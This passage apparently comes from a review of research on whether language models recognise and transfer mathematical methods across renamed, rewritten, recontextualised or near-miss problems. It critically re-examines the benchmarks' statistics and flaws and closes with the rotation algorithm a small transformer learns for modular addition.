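Hao and colleagues gave 18 models one attempt at each problem. Language models graded the answers against reference solutions. They graded the 803 proofs very strictly and the 248 calculations mainly by the final answer.

| Model | Originals (%) | Random-string names (%) | Kernel rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
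| o3 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the kernel rewrites than on the originals. The average drop was about 10 points, compared with about 2 for the surface renames, and the strongest models dropped as much as the mid-level ones. Hao and colleagues concluded that current models' main remaining weakness in advanced mathematics is carrying a plan through when the setting changes.

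Contamination could account for part of the drop. An earlier public benchmark, Putnam-AXIOM, included 518 of these problems. Kernel rewrites lowered the models' scores by an average of 12.1 points on those problems and 7.7 points on the other 533. Models may have seen more of the first group in training, although the two groups may also differ in difficulty and topic.

### A loss rate needs a baseline

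Hao and colleagues also calculated how often a model fails the variant of a problem that it solved in its original form. If b is the number of problems solved only as originals and s is the number solved both ways, the loss rate is

L = b / (b + s).

Pooled across all models, the loss rate was 57.3% for kernel rewrites and 33.8% for surface renames. At face value, renaming the letters makes models fail about a third of the problems they can solve.

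But a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If it has a 50% chance on every problem in a set, it will miss half of the problems it solved the first time when it tries them again, which is a 50% loss rate on unchanged problems. A loss rate based on single attempts therefore means little without a baseline from re-running the originals, which Hao and colleagues don't give for the 18 models.

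The helpful descriptions can serve as a control because they barely affect accuracy. They lowered it by 0.8 points on average, yet models failed 30% of the problems they had solved in the original form. The average model solved 28.3% of the originals, so those losses alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 8.5 points. It must therefore have gained about 7.7 points from problems it had missed before. Chance produces gains and losses that nearly cancel like this. For some problems, the renaming can't have had any effect. The buoy question, for example, contains no letters to rename, so all four "renamed" versions are word for word the same as the original.

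The kernel loss rate of 57% should therefore be compared with roughly 30%, not with zero. The difference is still large, and repeated runs confirm that it isn't a fluke. Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer Chinese model, three times on the same 87 problems. It solved 43.7%, 43.7% and 40.2% of the originals and 17.2%, 21.8% and 20.7% of the kernel rewrites. The drop ranged from 19.5 to 26.4 points and was statistically significant each time. A proper baseline would require knowing how many individual problems changed from right to wrong between runs of the originals, which these totals don't show.

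The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did much worse on kernel rewrites. Of 100 sampled problems, 76 had usable answers to both versions, and the rest were lost to technical failures. On those 76, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%, with 24 problems going from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The drop of 23.7 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few pairs its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 10 to 37 points. The missing answers may also affect the result, since 21 of the 100 kernel rewrites got no valid solution, compared with 11 of the originals.

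### Were the rewrites harder?

To check whether difficulty explains the drop, Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare how hard the two problems were in each of the 1,051 pairs. They gave it both problems with their solutions, in random order, without identifying the original or including any model's results. It rated the two problems equally hard in 537 pairs, the rewrite harder in 487 and the rewrite easier in 27.

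On the 537 equally hard pairs, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a drop of 3.4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8). Surface renames of the same problems lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The average drop over the whole benchmark was about 10 points, so the other 514 pairs must have dropped by about 17. Models solved fewer of the originals in the equally hard pairs, which left less room for accuracy to fall, but this explains only part of the difference, because the relative drop was also smaller, at 16% for those pairs and about 35% for the whole benchmark.

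Difficulty may therefore explain much of the main result. The remaining drop is 3.4 points, only 1.4 points more than the largest drop from renaming. It is probably real, since 17 of the 18 models showed it. A second check kept only the 333 pairs in which neither the problem nor the solution had become much longer or shorter. In those pairs, the kernel drop was 5.6 points, compared with at most 3.1 for the renames. But a language model's judgment and the length of a text are both rough measures of difficulty, so harder problems could also explain some of the remaining drop.

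Some rewrites are also faulty. Hao and colleagues describe four cases in which o3 solved the original and failed the kernel rewrite, as examples of a model losing the plan. One original concerns three infinite series, u, v and w, and asks for a proof that

u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1.

In the rewrite, the constant term of u is 2 instead of 1, and the task is to prove that the same expression always equals 8. The expression actually equals 8 + x⁶/120 plus higher powers of x, so no proof is possible.

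Two more of the four cases are doubtful. The first asks for the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve. o3 gave the straight-line distance, which is a reasonable reading, but the expected answer was the length along the curve. In the second, the original problem offered a choice of two questions. o3 answered one, and the rewrite was based on the other.

All of these variants had passed the five judges twice. Hao and colleagues put the chance of a flawed variant getting through at less than one in ten billion, but that calculation assumes the judges make independent mistakes, and all five are the same model. Four chosen examples can't show how common such faults are. A manual check of 10% of the variants found no substantive errors, although the false identity suggests faults are easy to miss.

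### Starting from an expert's first steps

If a model fails a variant because it can't find the right plan, showing it the start of that plan should help. Hao and colleagues tested this on four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They had each model retry the variants it had failed after solving the original problem. In one condition the model got no help, and in another it got the opening of an expert solution to the variant, usually cut off after the first equation.

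For renamed problems, the expert opening raised the success rate from 23–27% to 35–44%, depending on the kind of rename. For kernel rewrites, it raised the rate from 16% to 23%. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, with the new names substituted, was not significantly better than no help. Hao and colleagues concluded that an expert opening fixes failures caused by renaming but not those caused by a new setting.

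The numbers don't support so sharp a contrast. On 118 renamed problems, only one of the two attempts was correct, and 90 times (76%) it was the one with the expert opening. For kernel rewrites, the same was true in 15 of 21 such cases (71%). Where the outcomes differed, the opening seems to have helped about equally often in both settings. The kernel result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with only 21 informative cases, that is weak evidence that the opening doesn't help.

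The unaided attempts matter more for judging the loss rate. Asking the model again recovered about a quarter of the failures on renamed problems and a sixth of those on kernel rewrites. Many of the recorded failures were therefore on problems the model could sometimes solve without help. The remaining failures are more common among kernel rewrites, as expected if those problems are harder.

### Other fields and other media

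A kernel rewrite stays within mathematics, whereas *ReTRE* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves problems into other fields to test whether it matters how far they move. Language-model agents rewrote problems from the MATH dataset into near versions, set in another scientific or technical field, and far versions, set in a field such as economics, law or psychology. The numbers and the answer usually stay the same. The agents also put the information into a table or into a picture that the model has to read together with the text. Of the 500 original problems, 306 made it into the benchmark.

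| Model | Original (%) | Near field (%) | Far field (%) | Table (%) | Picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.1 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 93.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with extended reasoning | 93.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 76.8 |

All seven models that Li and colleagues tested did worse in near fields and worse still in far ones, with average losses of 7.6 and 11.0 points. About two thirds of the far-field loss was therefore already present in near fields. This does not fit neatly with their description of performance as relatively stable under near transfer and substantially lower under far transfer.

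Some near versions change the original problem very little. One original asks what power of 4 equals 8. Its near version describes a system whose capacity after x iterations "is modeled as 4ˣ", and asks for x when the capacity is 8. The near version still states the equation, so a model has hardly any structure to find. A loss of several points on rewrites like this suggests that something besides the distance between fields is lowering the scores.

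Wrong answer keys may explain part of the loss. Two graduate students with a mathematics background checked the variants of 50 problems and found the reference answer correct in 96% of near-field versions and 98% of far-field versions. Errors at those rates could account for up to 4 points of the near-field loss and 2 points of the far-field loss. Subtracting the full amounts would leave losses of about 4 points in near fields and 9 in far ones, so distance would matter more than the raw scores suggest. These corrections are very rough, because one problem in a sample of 50 is worth 2 points. The students also rated about 95% of the versions in both groups as sharing at least some of the original's core reasoning steps.

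Changing the medium had much more varied effects. Tables made almost no difference on average, though the smallest Gemini model, without extended reasoning, improved from 85.6% to 90.2%. With pictures, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 13.1 points, while the same small Gemini model's fell by only 0.3. As with scrambled text, a low score on pictures may reflect trouble reading the problem more than trouble carrying over the method.

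Li and colleagues applied the same rewriting to 103 graduate-level science questions. Moving a question from chemistry to another field would normally change the facts needed to answer it, so the agents invented a fictional world for each question and stated its rules in the text. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91.3% to 82.5% on the near versions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning rose from 58.3% to 66.0%. Stating the rules may have helped Haiku where it didn't know the science. The human checkers rated only about half of these versions as similar to the original in their reasoning steps, which makes the versions a weaker test of transfer than the mathematical ones.

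### The same steps with different knowledge

ISOSCI takes the opposite approach, keeping the steps the same but changing the knowledge the model must supply. Abdaljalil and colleagues require the two science problems in each pair to share no domain knowledge, come from different fields and belong to the same broad type. The facts needed for one problem must also match those needed for the other one to one, so that swapping them turns one solution into the other. The benchmark has 144 pairs from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science.

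In one pair of problems, the first is to find the pressure of a gas and the second is to find the acidity of a solution. To solve either, you recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate. But the gas formula, P = nRT/V, uses only multiplication and division, while the acid formula, pH = −log√(KₐC), also uses a square root and a logarithm. The solutions share an outline but not the same mathematical operations, so this isomorphism is much looser than the one between filling a tank and walking along a road.

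Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to test what models gain from extended reasoning, the long working that some can write before they answer. They argued that if it makes a model better at carrying out the steps, it should help with both problems in a pair. If it mainly helps the model recall facts, it should often help with only one. They compared five reasoning models or settings with standard counterparts. Performance improved on at least one problem in 69 pairs, and in 63 of those it improved on only one. They concluded that extended reasoning mainly helps models retrieve knowledge.

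Chance would produce nearly the same pattern. Two of the five comparisons each tested one model with its reasoning setting on and off. Turning it on changed 21 of Qwen3-32B's answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the counts were 8 and 9, so each model's total of correct answers changed by only one. If Qwen3's 21 improvements had fallen at random among the 288 problems, we would expect fewer than one pair to improve on both sides, compared with the two observed, and nearly all the gains would look "knowledge-dependent".

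There is even a hint of the reverse in the comparison between QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-72B, a standard model. Results improved on both problems in four pairs, while chance would produce about 0.8 such pairs. But these are different models, and the problems in a pair may simply be similar in difficulty.

The reasoning switch may also have had little effect, because the prompt in both settings included an instruction to think step by step. In a check of 20 pairs of responses, the final answers were about equally long with the switch on or off. Qwen3 gave no usable answer to about 30% of the problems in each setting, often because it ran out of space.

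At least one pair breaks the benchmark's rules. Both problems ask for the probability that the average of a random sample falls within a given range, so they need the same statistical theorem rather than different scientific facts. The answer key lists 0.6247 for both. That is correct for the physics version, which is about oxygen intake, but the chemistry version uses different numbers and its answer is about 0.878. A model that calculates both answers correctly can therefore show an improvement only on the physics version.

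ISOSCI therefore does not show whether extended reasoning helps with the steps, the facts or both. It does suggest that turning on extended reasoning made little difference for these two models on short textbook problems, which are solved mostly by applying one formula.

### Turning a story back into mathematics

Problems in practice rarely come with their equations written out. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on abstract competition problems rewritten as realistic scenarios. Their benchmark, ContextMATH, uses problems from MATH and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. The simpler versions put the same conditions and numbers into a story. The harder versions also hide some of the conditions. For example, one replaces "25 indicator lights" with a set of lights from which exactly 300 different pairs can be chosen.

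GPT-5 scored 90% on the original AIME problems from both 2024 and 2025. When the problems were set in a story, its score fell to 83.3% for 2024 and 80% for 2025. With hidden conditions, it fell to 80% for 2024 and 66.7% for 2025. DeepSeek-R1 fell further on the 2024 problems, from 93.3% to 70% with a story and 66.7% with hidden conditions. The 15 commercial models lost an average of 13 points with a story and 20 with hidden conditions.

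With a story, GPT-5 solved two fewer problems in one year and three fewer in the other, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 solved seven fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. Cao and colleagues wrote two more sets of stories for the 2024 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 again averaged 70% over all three sets, so its lower score didn't depend on one unlucky set of stories.

The results with hidden conditions are weaker evidence about transfer, because these versions are harder by design. Rewriting a problem can also introduce errors. One original problem is about three whole numbers that are at most 3⁶, or 729. In the harder version, the numbers become the step counts of three drones, which must stay "below a certain threshold" that the solver can work out to be 729. The word "below" excludes 729 itself, which changes the answer from 735 to 422. The error remained even though three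 experts had reviewed the problems and the paper includes this one as an illustration.

A model can fail a scenario by setting up the wrong mathematics, which Cao and colleagues call a formulation error, or by making a mistake after setting up the right mathematics. They had GPT-5 classify the failures of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on scenarios where the failing model had solved the original problem. About 80% were formulation errors. In one of these, the time a gear takes to turn once is adjustable, but the gear must not exceed six turns a minute. DeepSeek-R1 missed that each turn must therefore take at least 10 seconds.

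They also measured formulation directly by asking models to write out only the abstract problem behind each scenario. They used another language model, o1-mini, to judge whether each result was equivalent to the original problem, and its judgments matched human judgments more than 90% of the time. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of the problems correctly and solved 82.7% of the scenarios it had formulated correctly.

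Cao and colleagues' figures suggest that a correct formulation is important but not indispensable to success, although they call it a prerequisite. GPT-5's formulation was correct in 85.6% of the scenarios it solved, hardly more than the 81.4% for all scenarios. Combined with its overall success rate, these figures imply that GPT-5 solved roughly 60% of the scenarios it had formulated wrongly, and that a correct formulation raises the chance of success by about 20 percentage points. Some of the formulations judged wrong may have been fine. In other cases, GPT-5 may have misread a scenario when asked to summarise it but understood it when solving it.

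Giving the calculation to other software separates the two kinds of error more cleanly. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) compares textbook versions of three hard optimisation problems, including colouring a network so that no neighbours match, with everyday situations that have the same constraints. In the most successful approach, a language model translated each problem into a linear program, a standard mathematical form, which other software then solved. The results still differed between the textbook and everyday versions. Because that software works the same way on both versions, the difference most likely comes from the language model's translation.

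## Can models tell problems that share a method from problems that only look alike?

A solver that relies on appearance can make two kinds of mistake. It may fail to use a method it knows because the problem has a new story, or it may use that method on a near-miss, a problem that looks similar but where the method doesn't work. Kernel rewrites can reveal only the first kind, because the old method still works on them. Some researchers have therefore designed tests in which the problem that looks most similar has a different structure and is the wrong match.

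### Searching for a disguised problem

One such test is a search, in which a program receives a problem and has to find an equivalent one in a large collection. The usual tool is an embedding model, a neural network that turns a whole text into a single vector. To compare two texts, the program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The program then ranks the collection by cosine, highest first.

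*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this kind from 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries. For about 15,000 of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote equivalent versions at three levels of disguise, along with near-misses. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 then checked the results, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which both models agreed. The originals and variants total 117,088 problems.

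One original problem is to find every positive integer n such that, whenever d divides n, d + 1 either divides n or is prime. The light disguise renames the letters and reorders the statement. The medium disguise describes a prime as a number with exactly two divisors. In the heavy disguise, a theatre manager arranges n seats in equal rows and finds that adding one seat to any row length that works gives either a prime or another length that works. One near-miss keeps most of the original wording but is about numbers d whose square divides n + 1.

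Wen and colleagues tested 27 models across three tasks, but used only seven of them, all embedding models, for this search. The best of the seven ranked the heavily disguised version first for 0.01% of queries, or one or two in 15,000. Google's gemini-embedding-001 ranked that version in the top ten for 53.7% of queries, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small did so for 2.2%. Even when the disguise was light, the best model ranked the right problem first for only 14.8% of queries.

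Wen and colleagues contrast this with how well other models solve problems. On 6,400 test problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. But different models did the searching and the solving, so the contrast doesn't show that any single model can use structure it fails to recognise.

### What a score of zero means

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, repeated the search with 500 of the problems and two embedding models, again using the full collection.

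| Embedding model | Disguise | Right problem first (%) | In first 5 (%) | In first 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | Light | 12.2 | 89.8 | 97.6 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Heavy | 0.0 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Light | 8.6 | 86.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Heavy | 0.0 | 2.8 | 21.0 |

Their abstract describes the right problem as nearly always in the top ten, which is true only under light disguise.

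One query asks for which positive integers n the inequality

√(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x

holds for every real x ≥ n. The answer is n = 1 and n = 2. The first search result was the same text with "<" changed to ">", at a cosine of 0.860. That version has no solutions at all, because the left side is less than n√x, which is smaller than x once x exceeds n². The lightly disguised equivalent, which renames n and uses a summation sign, came fourth, at 0.821.

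The 0% score under heavy disguise is less informative than it looks. The collection contains all three equivalents of each query, and when the heavily disguised one is the target, the other two count as wrong. A search would still score 0% if it ranked all three above everything else but put the most similar one first.

A fairer measure is how often the first result is any true equivalent. By Rashid and Kellis's counts, the Gemini model ranked a true equivalent first for 74 of the 500 queries (15%), and the Qwen model did so for 50 (10%). The embedding models still failed badly, since the first result was one of the query's own near-misses for 420 queries with Gemini and 446 with Qwen.

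The near-misses also make the test much harder than an ordinary search. Rashid and Kellis re-sorted the first ten results by surface measures, such as the number of words shared with the query, and the mathematical search did no better or slightly worse. The same re-sorting improved a search through records of household tasks, which had no planted lookalikes. An ordinary collection of mathematics problems probably falls between the two.

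These results are weak evidence about models that reason in steps. An embedding model must compress each problem into one vector before comparing them, and it can't work through either one. Changing one character out of a hundred barely moves the vector, even if the change reverses the problem. A language model can read both problems together, detect a reversed sign and work out what follows from it.

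### Letting a language model choose

Rashid and Kellis also gave the first ten results to a language model, which read them alongside the query and picked the one that needed the same method. They tried three such judges: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their measure of success is the share of the recoverable gap,

share = (F′ − F) / (T − F),

where F and F′ are the percentages of queries with the right problem first before and after the judge's choice, and T is the percentage with the right problem somewhere in the first ten. A judge that always picked the right problem when it was available would score 100%. The three judges scored between 5% and 63%.

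Haiku's results look especially erratic. On the Gemini model's lists, it closed 58.1% of the gap under light disguise but only 5.4% under heavy disguise. A change in which answer counted as right could explain the drop. The query and the collection are the same at both levels, so Haiku saw the same ten candidates and presumably made the same choice both times. This explanation is simpler than Rashid and Kellis's conclusion that Haiku's gains shrink as the disguise gets heavier.

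Haiku picked the lightly disguised version for about 62% of queries and the heavily disguised one for about 3%. At least 65% of its choices were truly equivalent problems, compared with 15% of the embedding model's first results. This small language model avoided most of the misleading problems that the embedding model ranked first, without writing out any reasoning.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the heavily disguised version more often, for about 25% of queries on the same lists. But a Gemini model had written the disguises, which may have made them easier for another Gemini model to recognise. Flash-Lite may also have remembered some of the problems, since its gain on these lists was 19.8 points larger for problems from famous competitions than for the rest. However, the other five combinations of judge and list showed no clear difference.

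The judges' instructions also don't quite match the scoring. The judges are told to pick the candidate that needs the same method, but the benchmark counts only an equivalent problem as correct. One near-miss of the square-root question has cube roots instead, and much the same argument may solve it. A judge that chose it could be right about the method and still be marked wrong.

### Recognising a renumbered graph

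Graphs can be used to test whether models recognize shared structure when the problems have no story. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. For example, the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 form a square, and so do 1–3, 3–2, 2–4 and 4–1.

Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 400 pairs of different graphs and 400 pairs in which the second graph was a renumbered copy of the first. The models correctly judged 91.5% to 100% of the different pairs to be different but recognised only 0% to 39.2% of the copies, depending on the prompt and how the text listed the graphs' edges.

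Gemini called almost every pair non-isomorphic, so its perfect score on the non-isomorphic pairs doesn't show that it compared the graphs. Llama did better in its best setting, recognising 39.2% of the isomorphic pairs and wrongly accepting only 1.8% of the non-isomorphic ones. It must have picked up some of the shared structure, although some of the isomorphic pairs were graphs with only five points, which are easier to match.

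Thushalika and colleagues never showed a model the same graph twice with the same numbering, so the failures may come mostly from a general tendency to answer "non-isomorphic" rather than from the renumbering. The models also had to answer with a single label and no working. Few people could match two graphs of 15 points that way, and the results don't show how a model would do if it could check possible matches step by step.

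### Using a familiar method where it fails

To test for the opposite mistake, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had twelve PhD students modify some of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, changing as little of the text as possible. A simple perturbation changes the answer but can still be solved by the original method, while a hard perturbation makes that method fail. The benchmark has 279 problems of each kind.

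In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in ten of them the three sit in consecutive seats, so the chance of this is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. Only two of the six possible orders for each consecutive group meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

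| Model | Originals (%) | Simple perturbations (%) | Hard perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. On the simple versions, most scores changed by about 5 points or less. But the hard versions usually need more advanced mathematics, so even a solver that never misapplied a method would lose points on them. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

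Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to hard versions where the model had solved an easier version, to find out how often the old method caused the error. They estimate that misapplied methods and similar carry-overs from the original caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In total, o1-mini failed 56 hard versions where it had solved an easier one, and Sonnet failed 115, so carry-overs would have caused errors on about 8% of all 279 hard problems for o1-mini and 10% for Sonnet. These estimates are very rough, since even with 20 solutions for each model, the 95% interval around o1-mini's 40% would run from about 19% to 64%.

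The models sometimes carried over the original question or answer instead of the method. One original problem is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation, and its hard version is to find only the smallest. In 20 attempts at the hard version, o1-mini gave the wrong answer five times, each time by listing both solutions, 10 and 13. It had done the mathematics correctly but answered the original question. Exact repeats of the original answer were less common, making up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard versions and 14 of GPT-4o's 169.

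Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue in *Syntactic Blind Spots* that sentence structure may also prompt the wrong approach. They tested five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on word problems. For each problem a model failed, they had a language model reword it to match the sentence structure of a problem the tested model had solved. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model and test. However, they re-asked only the failed problems, so scores could rise but not fall. Any rewording might have led to correct answers on some of them, and they didn't compare theirs with an arbitrary one. They checked only ten of the rewordings by hand, so others may also have made the mathematics easier.

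### Carrying a statement into a neighbouring field

A familiar result can also fail in a new setting where a condition it depends on no longer holds. A vector space is a collection of objects that can be added together and multiplied by numbers from a field, a number system that allows division by anything except zero. A module is defined the same way, except that the multipliers come from a ring, where division may be impossible. Every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks that combine to make each element in exactly one way, but this result can fail for modules.

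Replacing "vector space" with "module" in "every vector space has a basis" gives the false claim that every module has a basis. The integers modulo 2 form a module over the integers but have no basis, because multiplying an element by 1, 3 or 5 gives the same result. A faithful translation would be "every module over a field has a basis." The condition is missing from the original because "vector space" already implies it.

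In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep such conditions. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, translated 45 statements in both directions between a narrower field and a more general one. The pairs of fields were vector spaces and modules, probability and measure theory, and set theory and category theory. The researchers judged separately whether a translation was true, whether it agreed with the original wherever both applied, and whether it covered the same objects.

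When models translated a statement into the more general field, the new statement covered more objects than the original in 60.6% of cases and never covered fewer. When they translated into the more specific field, the new statement covered fewer objects in 28.3% of cases and more in 0.3%. All seven models showed this pattern, with Claude Opus 5 widening the smallest share of statements (46.7%) and Claude Sonnet 5 the largest (73.3%). But 95.6% to 100% of the translations into the more general field agreed with the original on the objects that both covered, so a check limited to those objects would miss the widening.

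Some theorems about vector spaces hold for all modules, so widening a statement is sometimes correct. In a separate set of 45 translations, Claude Opus 5 kept the original limits in 6 of the 12 cases where dropping them would have made the statement false, and in none of the 21 cases where dropping them would have changed nothing. The model seems to consider somewhat whether a condition matters, but it may still have turned up to six true statements into false ones.

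When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 5 to state every hypothesis that the translation needed, 33 of 37 translations into the more general field mentioned the missing condition, up from 8. The model also kept the condition more often in the other direction, where the vocabulary already implies it (25 cases, up from 19). The researchers take this as a sign that the instruction doesn't help the model recognize when a condition is needed. But a redundant condition does no harm, so the instruction is still useful to someone who wants a correct statement.

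### Does a related solution help?

Finding a problem with the same method is useful only if the solver can then apply its solution. Rashid and Kellis tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash could do this on 210 olympiad problems. The model attempted each problem without help, then with a problem that looked similar but was unrelated, and then with an equivalent problem and its full solution. Its accuracy was between 67% and 70% in all three conditions. With the equivalent problem's solution, it solved 10 problems it had failed without help, but failed 13 it had solved without help.

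Rashid and Kellis explain that the model had almost no room to improve, since on the 127 problems where it finished all three attempts, at least 97.6% of its answers were correct in every condition. This accounts for why the finished answers didn't get better, but not why the model ran out of space on about 31% of the problems. A solver that recognised the equivalence could have adapted the given solution and stopped early, so either the model didn't recognise that the solution applied, or it worked through the problem at full length anyway.

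Wen and colleagues ran a similar test with 35 real olympiad problems. An expert had paired each one with another problem that shares an idea. One pair consists of a Chinese problem about products of 2,014 and 4,028 consecutive numbers and a Russian one about products of a billion and two million. Seven models attempted each problem with no example, with a solved problem chosen by an embedding model, and with the expert's choice and its solution.

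On average across the models, human graders marked 62% of answers correct when the models had no help, 67% when they had the embedding model's choice and 67% when they had the expert's. With language models as graders, the averages were 62%, 60% and 65%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gained 12.5 points from the expert's choice under human grading, but with 35 problems, even that is weak evidence of a benefit.

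MATH-Perturb gives clearer evidence that a model can use a method it has been shown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.4% of the simple perturbations without an example and 62.4% when given a random solved problem from the same subject. When given the original problem and its solution, it solved 83.2%. This improvement resembles that of the students who could use the general's story once they had a hint, though the solution may also have given Sonnet information it lacked.

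Showing Sonnet the original solution raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 49.5% even on the hard perturbations, where the original method no longer works unchanged. Sonnet gained 57 correct answers and lost 27, while o1-mini gained 24 and lost 24. Huang and colleagues blame the new errors on the misleading example, but some would probably have occurred anyway, because a model's answers can vary between identical attempts. Sonnet solved the hard round-table problem in only half of 20 such attempts.

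Reed and colleagues' students could use solutions they would not have picked. To test whether a language model can too, researchers would have to ask it which problems share a method, then have the same model solve those problems with and without the matching solution. Wen and colleagues used different models for matching and solving, as did Rashid and Kellis. Huang and colleagues tested only solving.

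## What algorithm does a small network learn, and do other networks learn the same one?

Researchers who look inside networks know most about very small ones that learn only modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the clock starts again after 12. Addition modulo 7 works the same way with the numbers 0 to 6, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2.

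### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems, and the network trained repeatedly on 30% of them. Before training, each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

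The network soon answered all its training questions correctly, but it had memorised the answers and did badly on questions held out of training. A model can score well on a benchmark in much the same way if its training data included the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, the network's accuracy on the held-out questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

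### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a modulus p and a whole-number frequency k, the network places the number a at the angle 2πka/p and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The frequency is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. This representation of a number as a position on a circle with a fixed period is called a Fourier feature.

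Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. If x is the angle of a and y the angle of b, two identities from school trigonometry give the sine and cosine of the total:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, which adds up one cosine for each frequency it uses:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

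A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. The correct answer therefore gets the highest possible score from every frequency.

With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 degrees apart, or about 51.4 degrees. If a = 5 and b = 4, then a sits at 257.1 degrees and b at 205.7 degrees. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 degrees after subtracting a full turn, and that is the position of 2.

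| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. With p = 113 they would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. But the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

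To test this account, the researchers removed each of the five frequencies from the network's final scores, and each removal made the network perform much worse. When they kept only those five frequencies, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%. These results would be hard to explain if the circles were a by-product that the network didn't use.

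The jump in accuracy follows a gradual change in the network. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies it would eventually use, and how well it performed without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers. It then developed the rotation algorithm until about pass 9,400, without visibly improving on unseen questions. Its accuracy on those questions jumped only after that, as the memorised answers faded.

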